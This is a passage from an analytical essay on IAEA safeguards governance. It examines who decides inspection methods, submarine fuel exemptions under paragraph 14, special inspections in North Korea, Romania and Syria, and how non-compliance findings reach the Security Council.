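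The Secretariat's yearly grades reflect a compromise. It maintains that it must look for undeclared material in every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but it gives the best grade only to states that also have an Additional Protocol.

### The state-level concept

The argument resumed in 2012 over how the Secretariat planned inspections. Under the older approach, staff applied standard criteria to each type of facility, so inspections of similar reactors in different countries were likely to be similar. Under the state-level concept, the basis of today's plans, staff consider the country as a whole. Inspectors can therefore visit a spent fuel pond less often if the country has no means of extracting the plutonium.

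The Secretariat had been moving in this direction since the Part 1 reforms, when it began to evaluate all the information it had about each state together. It regarded the wider use of the concept as a management matter. Russia objected that the staff were changing the basis of safeguards without the Board's consent. It feared that inspectors would treat countries differently because of political impressions or other governments' intelligence. Iran and several other countries had similar concerns. Standard criteria may waste inspectors' time, but they let a government compare its treatment with its neighbour's and see whether it is fair, which is harder when each country has its own confidential plan.

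Rockwood wrote that Russia's reasons "were not entirely apparent". Giuseppe Napoli, a reader commenting on Joyner's reply in Arms Control Law, blamed the Secretariat for presenting the idea under one name after another, including "safeguards driven by information" and "objective driven safeguards". His comment is weak evidence of what Russian diplomats thought, but a government would have had reason to be wary of a method whose name kept changing.

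Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, sent the Board a paper explaining the concept in 2013. Governments asked for more detail at the September meetings, and a year of consultations followed. In August 2014 he issued a much fuller supplement, the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2014), which placed the concept within the existing legal framework. The General Conference listed his main assurances in a resolution that September. The concept would create no new rights or obligations for states or the Agency, and would not change how existing ones were interpreted. It would apply to each state only within the scope of that state's agreement, and would not replace an Additional Protocol. The Secretariat would consult each state when developing a plan for that state.

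The Board took note of the supplement in September 2014. The Secretariat kept its method, and Russia and the other critics got written limits they could cite to the staff if a plan went too far. The Board did not decide whether the Secretariat had needed its approval, or would need it for the next change. Nor did it resolve the dispute about completeness, since a promise not to reinterpret an agreement is of limited use when governments disagree about what it means.

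Amano's assurances also made it easier to avoid a vote, because if the concept changed nobody's rights, the Board had nothing to approve. That is legally correct, but a government may care less about its formal rights than about how often inspectors come and what they ask. The Secretariat can change both a great deal within its existing rights.

### Nuclear-powered submarines

The dispute over submarines concerns paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, which has been in the model agreement since the beginning and is often called Article 14 because it has that number in many states' agreements. The NPT forbids nuclear weapons but not nuclear-powered submarines, and paragraph 14 lets a state withdraw nuclear material from ordinary safeguards for a permitted military use of this kind. The state must first make an arrangement with the Agency, and the exemption lasts only while the material is in that use.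 No state has ever completed such an arrangement.

Australia could be the first country to use paragraph 14. Under AUKUS, a pact it announced with Britain and the United States in September 2021, it plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines. British and American submarines run on highly enriched uranium and can stay at sea for months, where no inspector can visit. Somebody has to decide what the Agency will check before the fuel goes into a submarine, while it is there, and after it comes out. Paragraph 14 refers only to "the Agency", without specifying whether that means the Board or the Director General.

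Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, considers the negotiation his own job. According to the AUKUS partners' account, recorded by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, he reaffirmed in his first report on the subject, in September 2022, that the Board had authorised him to conclude and implement safeguards agreements. In March 2023 Australia formally asked to begin negotiations. Grossi responded in a statement from the IAEA (2023) that the arrangement must conform strictly to the existing legal framework, and that he would send the finished text to the Board "for appropriate action". So the staff would negotiate in confidence, and governments would see the text once it was finished.

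China wants governments involved from the start. It has repeatedly put AUKUS on the Board's agenda and has pressed for talks among all member states. Its ambassador, Li Song, told the Board on 18 November 2026 that the same should apply to South Korea's planned submarines. Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026) reports that he argued that the Board and all member states should decide how the Agency monitors the fuel, and that technical talks between the Agency and Seoul were not enough. He called the South Korean project the second case, after AUKUS, of a transfer of nuclear material for non-peaceful purposes.

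The AUKUS partners reply that every state has the right to discuss its safeguards with the Agency in confidence. The FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) calls China's agenda item "politically motivated" and warns that political interference would weaken the Agency's technical authority. It also calls suggestions that the Board would be bypassed "categorically false".

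China is a military rival of all three partners and has an obvious interest in delaying their submarines, but some critics have no such interest. Rauf (2022), in *IAEA safeguards the continuing challenge of nuclear submarines*, complained that Grossi's first report covered mainly procedure, neglected the hard technical questions and relied on some doubtful readings of the NPT. An article in InDepthNews argued that the arrangements for Australia and for Brazil, which is developing its own nuclear submarine, would set precedents for any other country that wants one, and named Japan and South Korea as candidates.

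The committee that wrote the Additional Protocol was open to all member states, which is a precedent for involving everybody. The Protocol, though, imposed duties that no state had yet accepted, whereas Australia is using a clause that has been in its agreement for decades. Grossi's case would be very strong if the clause set out what an arrangement should contain. But it leaves most of that open, so the first arrangement will probably serve as a model whether or not anyone intends it to. According to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, in *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, the partners reject a single model because submarine programmes differ. This is fair on the technical details, but a later applicant could still ask for any exemption that Australia had received.

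Nobody has defined "appropriate action" either. The Board approves safeguards agreements but not the Subsidiary Arrangements that fill in their details, and a paragraph 14 arrangement resembles both in some ways. The Board might approve the text, reject it, send it back or take note of it. The three partners' treaty, in force since January 2025, allows them to transfer nuclear material to Australia only once the arrangement is in place. If the arrangement needs the Board's approval, a majority of the Board could delay the submarines.

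*Agenda item 11* (2026), by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, reports that the talks with Australia were still going on in June 2026. They covered matters including how to draw the material balance area for the new facilities. Inspectors had already used complementary access and taken environmental samples in connection with the programme. In September, The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reported that South Korea had given formal notice that it also wanted paragraph 14 talks. Grossi issued a first report on South Korea's project in November, and South Korean officials described the report as positive, according to *IAEA gives positive assessment of S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (Jung, 2026). The United States backed Grossi's authority to negotiate. He has so far prevailed on who conducts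 the talks, but the Board has not yet had a finished text to act on.

### When does method become policy?

The best starting point is the Secretariat's 1995 question of whether a state would have to give something it had not already promised. If it would, as with access to mines and workshops, the matter is clearly one of policy, so governments must write the new rule and each state must accept it.

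A change that requires no new promises from states can still be a matter of policy. The state-level concept required none, but it gave the staff more freedom to treat countries differently. The submarine arrangement rests on an old promise whose terms are still largely undecided, and the staff who work them out will be deciding how far other states can remove bomb-usable material from ordinary inspection. Both are policy questions, even if only engineers work on them, because competent experts could reasonably reach different answers and their choice would affect how governments stand in relation to one another.

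No organ of the Agency is responsible for announcing when this happens. The Secretariat usually acts on its own view of its powers, and the Board gets involved if enough governments object. This lets inspectors start using helpful techniques such as environmental sampling quickly. But it also rewards governments that complain loudly, and the Board can let the work continue by taking note, without settling who was right. As a result, lawyers disputing what inspectors could look for in Iran could still use Brazil's March 1995 objection eighteen years later.

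## Who can order a special inspection, and what happens when a state refuses?

The ordinary safeguards agreement gives inspectors one way into a place that a state has never declared, the special inspection. The Director General can ask for one without a vote of the Board, but neither he nor the Board can force a state to let inspectors in. Lawyers even disagree about whether a state that refuses has broken its agreement.

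### The steps in the model agreement

Paragraph 73 of the IAEA's model agreement allows a special inspection for either of two reasons. The first is to check a special report, such as one a state sends when nuclear material may be missing. The second is that the Agency considers its information, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, not "adequate" for its responsibilities. The Agency does not have to prove or even allege cheating. In practice the Director General decides with his staff whether the information is adequate, and he does not need any government's agreement.

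An inspection is special if it exceeds the yearly amount of routine inspection, or if it gives inspectors access to information or places beyond their usual access. A special inspection could therefore be a few extra days at a declared reactor. The serious disputes have been about undeclared places, where the state's position is stronger. Paragraph 77 requires the state and the Agency to consult "forthwith". The Agency may then make extra inspections, but it may enter additional places only "in agreement with the State".

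A British minister told Parliament that special inspections have no fixed notice period (Hansard, 1992). The Agency gives notice as soon as it can after consulting the state, and the notice is normally part of the consultation. A state with something to hide will therefore know where the inspectors want to go before it agrees to let them in.

If the state refuses, either side can use the agreement's dispute procedure. Under paragraph 21, the state may ask the Board to consider the question, and the Board must invite it to join the discussion. Under paragraph 22, either the state or the Agency can demand arbitration. Each names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third as chairman. If one side has not named an arbitrator after 30 days, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. The same applies if there is no chairman after another 30 days. A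 state could therefore use these deadlines to delay the formation of the full tribunal by two months. The tribunal's decisions require two of the three votes and bind both sides.

A state could empty a building in that time, but paragraph 18 gives the Board a faster route. If the Board decides that a step is "essential and urgent" for verification, it can "call upon" the state to take it without delay, even during arbitration.

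As a last step, the Board can find under paragraph 19 that the Agency cannot rule out diversion, and can report this finding to the Security Council. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Paragraph 22 excludes the finding from arbitration, so the state cannot appeal it to a tribunal.

Before the Gulf War this procedure was rarely used. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from an American government laboratory, former IAEA staff recall a general reluctance to use it, because a request implied that the state was under suspicion. In December 1991, after the discoveries in Iraq, the Secretariat gave the Board a paper on special inspections. Following long consultations within and between the regional groups, the Board in February 1992 reaffirmed the Agency's right to make special inspections "when necessary and appropriate",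 and its right of access to additional information and locations. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992), the Board also expected such inspections to happen only "on rare occasions".

In 1992 the Board confirmed the IAEA's existing power to conduct special inspections but did not expand it. The Board's wording also included a phrase that any state later under suspicion could quote to argue against an inspection.

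### Is a refusal a breach?

Joyner, the international lawyer who disputed the Agency's duty to look for undeclared material, thinks a state may refuse a special inspection. He made this argument in Arms Control Law's *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?*, after press reports that the United States might seek such an inspection at an Iranian military site. He argues that access under paragraph 77 depends on the state's agreement. The Board can at most "call upon" the state, which he writes that international lawyers understand as a non-binding exhortation. On his reading, a state that refuses has not violated any obligation, so the Board has no non-compliance to report to the Security Council.

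Several former officials and arms control specialists have assumed the opposite. *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria* (Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt, 2009) urged the Agency to stop asking Syria for voluntary access and to invoke a special inspection, which would make its requests "legally binding". It argued that the Board should find Syria in non-compliance if it refused. *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (Heinonen, 2010) counted special inspections among the Agency's full inspection rights. Heinonen and Goldschmidt had both run the Agency's safeguards department, so they knew how the staff understood the power, but the staff's understanding does not settle what states agreed to.

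Joyner has the better reading of the opening stage, because the phrase "in agreement with the State" would be pointless if a letter from the Director General created a duty to open the building. Such a letter does create a duty to consult.

He is much less convincing about what comes next, partly because he misdescribes the procedure. Paragraph 21 gives the state a right to a hearing before the Board, and paragraph 22 provides for arbitration. He writes instead that paragraph 21 provides for arbitration and paragraph 22 for referral to the International Court of Justice. The Court never hears the case; its only role is that its President can fill an empty seat on the tribunal.

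The error affects Joyner's conclusion. If the tribunal ruled that inspectors needed access, the state would have to comply, because the award is binding. A refusal that was lawful before the ruling could become a plain breach after it. Joyner mentions arbitration but treats it as close to a dead end, although it is the one route that clearly creates an obligation.

He also leaves out paragraph 19, which lets the Board go to the Security Council without finding a breach if the Agency cannot rule out diversion. A state's refusal will often be the reason it cannot. Acton and colleagues also rely on paragraph 19, so their advice to the Board holds even if they are wrong that the first request binds the state.

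A state's duty to admit inspectors probably begins when the Board decides that access is essential and urgent, not when the Director General requests it. "Call upon" is soft language, as Joyner argues. But the Board calls for "the required action", which the state must take without delay whether or not a dispute is pending, and it would be odd for a mere exhortation to take effect in spite of an arbitration. States also promise in paragraph 3 to cooperate with the Agency in carrying out safeguards, and a flat refusal after the Board's decision seems hard to reconcile with that promise. No tribunal has ruled on the point, so the best available evidence is what the Board did when a state first refused.

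### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force until 10 April 1992. On 4 May it sent the Agency its initial report, which listed what North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory, a nearly finished plant at Nyongbyon for separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel. North Korea said it had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods from a small experimental reactor.

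Blix visited that month and asked whether the engineers had first built a pilot plant. According to his briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), his hosts replied that they had gone straight from separating a few grams in a 1970s experiment to building the Radiochemical Laboratory. The inspectors who followed him took samples, using methods that had improved greatly because of Iraq. Former staff recall in the PNNL oral history that the North Koreans readily let inspectors wipe surfaces, not knowing how much the traces would reveal.

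Separating plutonium from spent fuel also produces radioactive waste, and the isotopes in both reflect how long the fuel was in the reactor. By July 1992 inspectors could see that North Korea's plutonium and waste samples did not match. The waste came from an operation whose plutonium North Korea had not declared, and the plutonium came from one whose waste it had not shown, so there seemed to have been several operations. Blix compared the samples to two gloves that do not make a pair, which meant two more gloves had to be somewhere. Inspectors could not tell from the analysis whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

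Inspectors looked for the waste rather than the plutonium, which is too easy to hide. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. On 14 September 1992, two Agency officials visited a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory. They saw a single storey under military control that held some military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed another storey below, which landscaping had since hidden. The layout of that lower storey strongly suggested a waste store.

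More pictures, taken that autumn, showed that workers had tried to hide a second location at Nyongbyon. They had covered what looked like a waste site with earth and planted trees and shrubs, and the road to the site had disappeared. Inspectors recognised the layout because they had seen a very similar one at Tuwaitha, outside Baghdad.

The Agency got the satellite pictures from what Blix called a third party, which North Korea identified as the United States.

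### Blix's request

Before requesting a special inspection, Blix tried to arrange an informal visit. North Korea had earlier invited Agency officials to see any site, declared or not, and on 30 November 1992 he asked its atomic energy minister, Choi Hak Gun, for a visit on that basis. He thought an informal visit would be easier for North Korea to accept and less dramatic than a special inspection, which the Agency had never used at an undeclared site. The minister did not refuse, but replied that taking samples would not be "normal" on such a visit.

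In January Blix mentioned the special inspection paragraphs for the first time, and sent a senior mission to Pyongyang to explain how serious the situation was. Another inspection team then spent nearly two weeks discussing the discrepancies, but the Agency still could not get into the two sites. North Korea objected that they were military sites unrelated to nuclear work, and that the Agency was relying on a third party's information. The Agency replied that its own samples had raised the doubts, that it could hardly ignore information about where the missing waste might be, and that military use did not exempt a site from inspection.

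Blix made the formal request on 9 February 1993, about seven months after the discrepancies appeared. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) and its sequel, *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993), give the following account of the next four months.

| Date in 1993 | Who acted | Step | Days since the request |
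|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Director General | Requests information and access to two sites | 0 |
| 25 February | Board | Declares access "essential and urgent" and wants a report within a month | 16 |
| 10 March | North Korea | Declines for the time being to receive inspectors | 29 |
| 12 March | North Korea | Announces its withdrawal from the NPT | 31 |
| 18 March | Board | Repeats the demand and calls for a report on 31 March | 37 |
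| 1 April | Board | Finds non-compliance and reports it to the Security Council | 51 |
| 11 May | Security Council | Calls on North Korea to comply | 91 |
| 11 June | North Korea | Suspends its withdrawal, a day before it would take effect | 122 |

In February the Board met in closed session because the evidence included confidential safeguards information. The Secretariat took the governors through the sample results and satellite pictures. Former staff recall this as the first time the Board had to listen to evidence about a particular state. The Board then adopted its resolution without a vote. Blix had been able to make the request without anyone's permission, but he needed the Board to turn it into a demand. The resolution's words "essential and urgent" brought the case under paragraph 18.

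North Korea said it was leaving the NPT because of Team Spirit, an American and South Korean military exercise, and the demand to inspect its military sites. It complained that the United States would ask to open one site today and another tomorrow, and that accepting would legitimise espionage. The fear was understandable, since North Korea was technically still at war and the pictures of the sites came from the United States. But it was a poor answer to the evidence from the samples, which inspectors had taken themselves with North Korea's permission. Blix also offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, provided that inspectors could still take samples.

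Withdrawal from the NPT requires three months' notice, so the safeguards agreement stayed in force until at least 12 June. Blix reminded the minister of this the day the announcement arrived. On 19 March he warned that without access he would have to report non-compliance when the Board met on 31 March. The day before the meeting, the minister replied that North Korea would consult about the safeguards agreement but would not discuss special inspections.

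On 1 April, China and Libya voted against the Board's resolution to send the case to the Security Council, and Pakistan, India, Syria and Vietnam abstained, according to The Independent. Both earlier resolutions had passed without a vote. Some governments had been willing to let the Board demand access but did not support going to the Security Council when North Korea refused.

That day the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and, separately, found under paragraph 19 that the Agency could not verify that nothing had been diverted. Blix's report listed the duty to cooperate and paragraphs 18, 73 and 77 among the provisions that North Korea was violating. The Board based its finding on that report, so it did not share Joyner's view that a refusal violates no obligation.

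The precedent is weaker than it looks because North Korea was by then turning away every inspection team. The report also listed its refusal of ad hoc inspections, and that refusal breaks the agreement under any interpretation. The resolution does not specify which refusal would have been enough on its own. A state that accepted ordinary inspections and closed only one undeclared building could still argue that its case was different.

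### The Security Council's answer

The Council first responded on 8 April with a statement by its president, which welcomed efforts to resolve the situation and encouraged the Agency to keep consulting North Korea. The UN Security Council's *Resolution S/RES/825(1993)* (1993) followed on 11 May, passing by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. It called on North Korea to comply with its safeguards agreement as the Board had specified in February, and asked Blix to continue consulting. The Independent reported that the drafters had worded the resolution carefully to avoid a Chinese veto, and that it mentioned further action if necessary but not sanctions. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war.

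The Council returned the case to Blix 91 days after his request and 40 days after the Board had referred it, and told him to continue talking. Blix had told the Council in April that when a state resists the Agency's rights, "the backing of the Security Council is required". The Council backed his demand but set no penalty for refusing it.

The United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal in June. North Korea then claimed a "unique" status, under which it would accept only the inspections needed to keep the Agency's existing information up to date. In August it let inspectors do little more than change tapes and batteries in surveillance equipment. At talks in Pyongyang in September, its officials declined to discuss access. They wanted the Agency to apologise for the special inspection request, cancel the Board's resolutions and call the responsible staff to account. In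 December Blix told the Board that safeguards no longer gave any meaningful assurance even about the plants North Korea had declared.

The dispute had begun over two hidden waste sites, and by the end of 1993 it covered the whole inspection system in the country.

The Agency then lost its other chance of learning how much plutonium North Korea had made. The fuel in the experimental reactor could show how the reactor had been operated. North Korea maintained that this was the original fuel, which would have left little opportunity to produce undeclared plutonium on a large scale. But if operators had replaced some of it earlier, undeclared plutonium could have come from the fuel they removed. To find out, inspectors needed to select certain rods as they left the reactor, store them separately and measure them later. They had explained this to North Korea as early as February 1993.

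On 12 May 1994 North Korea told the Agency that it had already started unloading the reactor. The Agency asked it to stop until inspectors could select the rods, and later proposed three ways to select them. On 30 May the president of the Security Council issued a statement strongly urging North Korea to preserve the possibility of measurement. North Korea continued unloading, and in early June Blix reported that measurement was no longer possible. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) calls the result irreversible.

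The Board stopped all but medical assistance to North Korea on 10 June, and three days later North Korea left the Agency. Contact between former US President Jimmy Carter and the North Korean president eased the crisis. But when Blix reported to the General Conference in September, 19 months after his request, North Korea had still not allowed inspectors into either waste site. Carter's contact led to a deal between the United States and North Korea, the Agreed Framework, on 21 October 1994, according to a chronology published by the IAEA. The deal included a freeze on North Korea's nuclear plants, which the Security Council asked the Agency to monitor the following month.

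The special inspection was only partly to blame for this. North Korea already had bad relations with the United States and South Korea, and it might have resisted any method of finding its plutonium. But later officials learned from the episode that the Agency could follow its procedure correctly, win the Board's support and convince the Security Council that the state should comply, and still be denied access.

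### Romania asks for an inspection

By then the Agency had completed one special inspection, which Romania itself had requested. The country's new authorities had discovered that scientists under the Ceaușescu regime had done undeclared experiments in separating plutonium, and they sent the Agency a special report about them on 29 April 1992.

Inspectors confirmed that the experiments took place in December 1985 and produced about 100 milligrams of plutonium, according to Blix's letter in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992). That is one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity, but Romania's failure to declare it was still a breach. Blix reported the breach to the Board on 17 June, 49 days after the request.

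The Board was satisfied that Romania had corrected the problem, thanked the government for coming forward, and reported the case to the Security Council "for information purposes". This report came before the North Korean referral, which *The Independent* later described as the Board's first report of non-compliance to the Council. The Romanian case attracted little attention because nobody wanted the Council to act on it.

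None of the legal difficulties arose in Romania. Its report met the first ground in paragraph 73, and its invitation supplied the agreement that paragraph 77 requires. The government also had a good political reason to invite inspectors, because the regime it had replaced had committed the offence, whereas North Korea's leaders would have been exposing their own conduct.

### The request nobody made in Syria

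In September 2007 an Israeli airstrike destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria. The Agency suspected the building had been an undeclared nuclear reactor. Inspectors found uranium particles at the site of a kind missing from Syria's declared stock, and had information suggesting that three other sites might be connected to it. Syria refused repeated requests for voluntary access. Acton and colleagues called it a textbook case for a special inspection, and Heinonen agreed a year later. The Director General never requested one, and the Board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011 without one having taken place.

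Acton and colleagues attributed the hesitation to North Korea, whose refusal had set off a crisis that nobody wanted to repeat. In November 2008, Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, opposed ending technical cooperation with Syria on reactor development, telling governments that people and countries are innocent until proven guilty. Acton and colleagues criticised applying this principle to states, because a state can prevent the proof by keeping inspectors out, whereas a suspect cannot call off a police investigation.

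Heinonen argued that some people had misread the Board's 1992 phrase "rare occasions" as a rule that the Agency should hardly ever use special inspections, even at an impasse. He took the phrase to mean that they would rarely be needed, because most states cooperate. South Korea and Libya, for example, had both failed to report nuclear activities, but the Agency got into every site it asked to see and needed no special inspection.

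Joyner suggests a more practical reason in his article. He thought requesting a special inspection in Iran would poison relations and produce nothing useful, since Iran could refuse. On that view, a Director General who keeps the power in reserve protects the Agency from a public defeat.

ElBaradei's principle cannot be the whole explanation, because Amano had succeeded him by early 2010 and did not make a request either. A mistaken reading of "rare" would not have kept two former heads of the safeguards department, or presumably their colleagues, from recognising an impasse. The memory of North Korea explains more. As long as the Director General asks for voluntary access, he can accept a partial answer and try again next month. Once he invokes paragraph 73 and the state refuses, he has to report to the Board, and the Board has to act or let everyone see that it won't. In 1993 only 51 days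 passed between the request and a finding of non-compliance. A Director General who doubts that the Board or the Security Council will support him therefore has a strong reason not to request a special inspection.

Waiting also has risks. Acton and colleagues warned that if the Agency did not request a special inspection in such a clear case, every later suspect could cite Syria as a precedent. To limit the consequences of a Syrian refusal, they proposed that the Board could find Syria in non-compliance but delay referring it to the Security Council, or refer it for information only, as it had done with Romania. Council members could also promise no sanctions if Syria then cooperated fully. This would have given Syria a reason to open its sites, though Syria would have had to trust a promise from governments that disagreed about it.

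### Challenge inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state, declared or not, to settle a question about compliance. Staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carry it out. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Joyner describes this procedure in his article to show what the IAEA lacks. The inspected state is legally required to cooperate, and refusing is a breach of the convention.

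If every member votes, the IAEA's Board needs 18 of its 35 governors to demand access, whereas an OPCW inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 members of the Executive Council vote to stop it. If 60 per cent of the members of each body opposed an inspection, the IAEA's Board would make no demand and the suspected state could stay silent, but the OPCW's inspectors would still go.

In a challenge inspection under the convention, a government also makes the accusation against another government, and the technical staff only carry out the visit. At the IAEA the Director General has to make the accusation, which puts the Agency's reputation for neutrality at risk. North Korea spent much of 1993 attacking the impartiality of Blix's staff. The drawback of the convention's procedure is that a rival can use it to harass a state or to look for military secrets. The Executive Council can reject abusive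 requests, but this is a limited protection because the accuser needs only eleven members to support it.

Reversing the default would have changed little in North Korea. The Board endorsed Blix's request in 16 days, and nobody insisted on a vote. North Korea would have been in breach a little earlier and with less room for legal argument, but it could still have kept inspectors out, since they are unarmed under both treaties. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the IAEA still had no access to key sites in Iran, although the ordinary inspection rules already applied to them.

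The Syrian case might have gone differently if any government that believed the evidence about Dair Alzour could have demanded an inspection of the other three sites in 2008, without waiting for ElBaradei or Amano to decide that the time was right. Syria would then have had to admit the inspectors or commit an undisputed breach. Governments would still have decided what to do next, as they do at the OPCW, where the Executive Council judges compliance from the staff's report.

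However, governments may not use a stronger inspection power. In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection. The convention removes the legal doubt and most of the need for votes, but a government that requests an inspection still has to accuse another state openly and could be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. IAEA Directors General have been wary of the same embarrassment.

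## Who decides that a state has broken its agreement and sends the case to the Security Council?

Under the Statute, the Board decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement, for example when inspectors find material the state never declared or the state shuts them out. If the Board decides that it has, which is called a finding of non-compliance, the Statute requires the Board to report the breach to the UN Security Council, a step usually called a referral. Governments have argued over almost every case, even though the Statute makes the process look automatic, and the Board never made a finding against two states whose undeclared nuclear work inspectors documented in detail.

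### "Shall report" and "may report"

Under Article XII.C of the Statute, inspectors who detect a breach tell the Director General, who must pass their report on to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance that the Board "finds to have occurred", and "shall report the non-compliance" to all member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. According to *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015), the drafters had in mind projects in which the Agency would supply a country with fuel or equipment. Governments now read the article as covering every safeguards agreement.

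Paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153 gives the Board more discretion. When the Agency cannot rule out diversion, the Board "may make the reports" described in Article XII.C. If a state never declared a small laboratory, it has broken its agreement and Article XII.C applies, even if inspectors have since accounted for all the material that passed through the laboratory. If a fire destroyed a plant's records, the state may have broken nothing, yet inspectors may be unable to rule out diversion. Paragraph 19 lets the Board report that case to the Council or wait for better information.

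The Agency also notifies the Council of any question within the Council's competence under a general clause, Article III.B.4, which doesn't require a finding against any state. Findlay suggests that the Agency could use this clause when suspicions are serious but the evidence is incomplete.

New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* stresses that "shall" in Article XII.C is mandatory. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the Agency's safeguards department until 2005, agrees that the Board must report any non-compliance it finds. But his *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) points out that the Statute sets no deadline for the report, and that the Board need not make a formal finding if it thinks the circumstances do not warrant one. A Board that wants to avoid a referral can therefore decline to make the finding, or make it and delay the report, and still respect the word "shall".

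Neither the Board nor the General Conference has ever agreed on a definition of non-compliance. The Agency's glossary defines it circularly, as a violation of a safeguards agreement, and its examples are too broad to settle a hard case.

### From the inspector to the boardroom

In practice, several people decide whether a case goes further before the Board hears of it. An inspector who finds an anomaly briefs a section head, who reports to a division director and the Deputy Director General for Safeguards. The deputy then decides whether the case is credible enough to take to the Director General. The first gap inspectors found in North Korea was about 60 grams of material, less than the 100 grams that staff normally count as a discrepancy, and they debated at length whether to tell Director General Hans Blix.

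The Director General has options that the Statute does not mention. He can call in the state's ambassador, write to a minister or visit the capital. He can also tell the Board about a problem orally, without putting it in writing. Findlay thinks it sensible to start at the lowest political level, because a breach may turn out to be innocent or the staff may be wrong. The drawback is that the Board learns of a case only when the Secretariat cannot settle it alone or chooses not to.

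A Director General can also report a problem without accusing anyone. In September 1981 the Director General told the Board that the Agency could no longer verify that fuel was staying in peaceful use at one reactor in India and another in Pakistan, but made clear that he was not alleging a breach. Both governments came under political pressure and accepted extra safeguards, and the Board never had to make a finding.

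### Who uses the word "non-compliance"?

In the first full case, Blix himself reported in July 1991 that Iraq had "not been in compliance" with its agreement, and the Board adopted that conclusion within days.

Twelve years later his successor, ElBaradei, refused to do the same for Iran. An Iranian opposition group had announced in August 2002 that Iran was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. When ElBaradei and his inspectors got there in February 2003, Iran admitted that Natanz was a uranium enrichment plant. The United States wanted an immediate finding and pressed ElBaradei to write "non-compliance" in his first report. He used the word "failures" instead, and in November 2003 he wrote of "breaches of its obligation to comply".

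The Agency's lawyers had advised ElBaradei that these expressions meant the same thing, and that he could decide whether and when to report non-compliance and what to call it. Rockwood told Findlay that the question had not come up before because governments had broadly agreed about Iraq, Romania and North Korea. Governments disagreed about Iran, and Washington wanted the word "non-compliance" because it could then argue that the Statute obliged the Board to go to the Security Council. ElBaradei said he avoided the word so as not to prejudice the Board.

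Australia's delegation argued at the time that leaving the word out was itself a political choice. Findlay disagrees. He thinks the Secretariat should describe the facts and leave governments to take responsibility for the accusation, and he welcomes the staff's 2003 decision to stop treating the word as required.

Findlay is right about who should make the accusation, but ElBaradei went beyond reporting facts. His November 2003 report added that there was "no evidence" so far linking Iran's undeclared work to a weapons programme. Findlay calls this technically true but unnecessary, and the American governor accused the Agency of dismissing what its own investigation had found. Peter Jenkins, then Britain's governor, later recalled that before the decisive vote in 2005 ElBaradei "made no secret of his self-assigned mission" to keep governments from a step he opposed. A Director General can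 influence the verdict without making the accusation himself, through what he emphasises and what he tells governors privately.

The Secretariat decides whether a state did something its agreement forbids, and the Board decides whether that amounts to non-compliance and should go to the Security Council. Because the Board has no inspectors of its own, it can hardly conclude that a state did something forbidden without the Secretariat.

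### Libya

The Board used this freedom most generously with Libya. On 19 December 2003 Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that he would give up the country's programmes for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Libya had spent more than a decade trying to develop uranium enrichment and had obtained documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon. British and American specialists had already visited more than ten sites without telling the IAEA. The two governments planned to remove the sensitive equipment themselves, but Libya insisted on having the IAEA verify what it had.

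ElBaradei's February 2004 report on Libya used the same phrase as his report on Iran, that the state was in breach of its obligation to comply. This time the Board made a finding of non-compliance within three weeks, on 10 March. It commended Libya for putting things right and had the case reported to the Security Council "for information purposes only", much as it had done with Romania in 1992. The Council welcomed Libya's decision in a statement in April.

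The Board cannot dictate what the Council does with a report, but the Council's five permanent members also sit on the Board, so they had presumably accepted the wording. Findlay explains that Libya, with the invasion of Iraq a year earlier in mind, wanted to be sure that no member would treat the referral as grounds for military action. Some governments also hoped to show Iran that a state that confessed would be treated well.

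Goldschmidt uses Libya's case to argue that a referral does not have to lead to punishment. The United States stopped applying one of its sanctions laws to Libya in the same month as the Security Council's statement, and by January 2008 Libya had a seat on the Council. This is good evidence that a referral can be harmless, but a weaker guide to other cases because Libya had settled with two permanent members before the Board met.

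### Iran from 2003 to 2006

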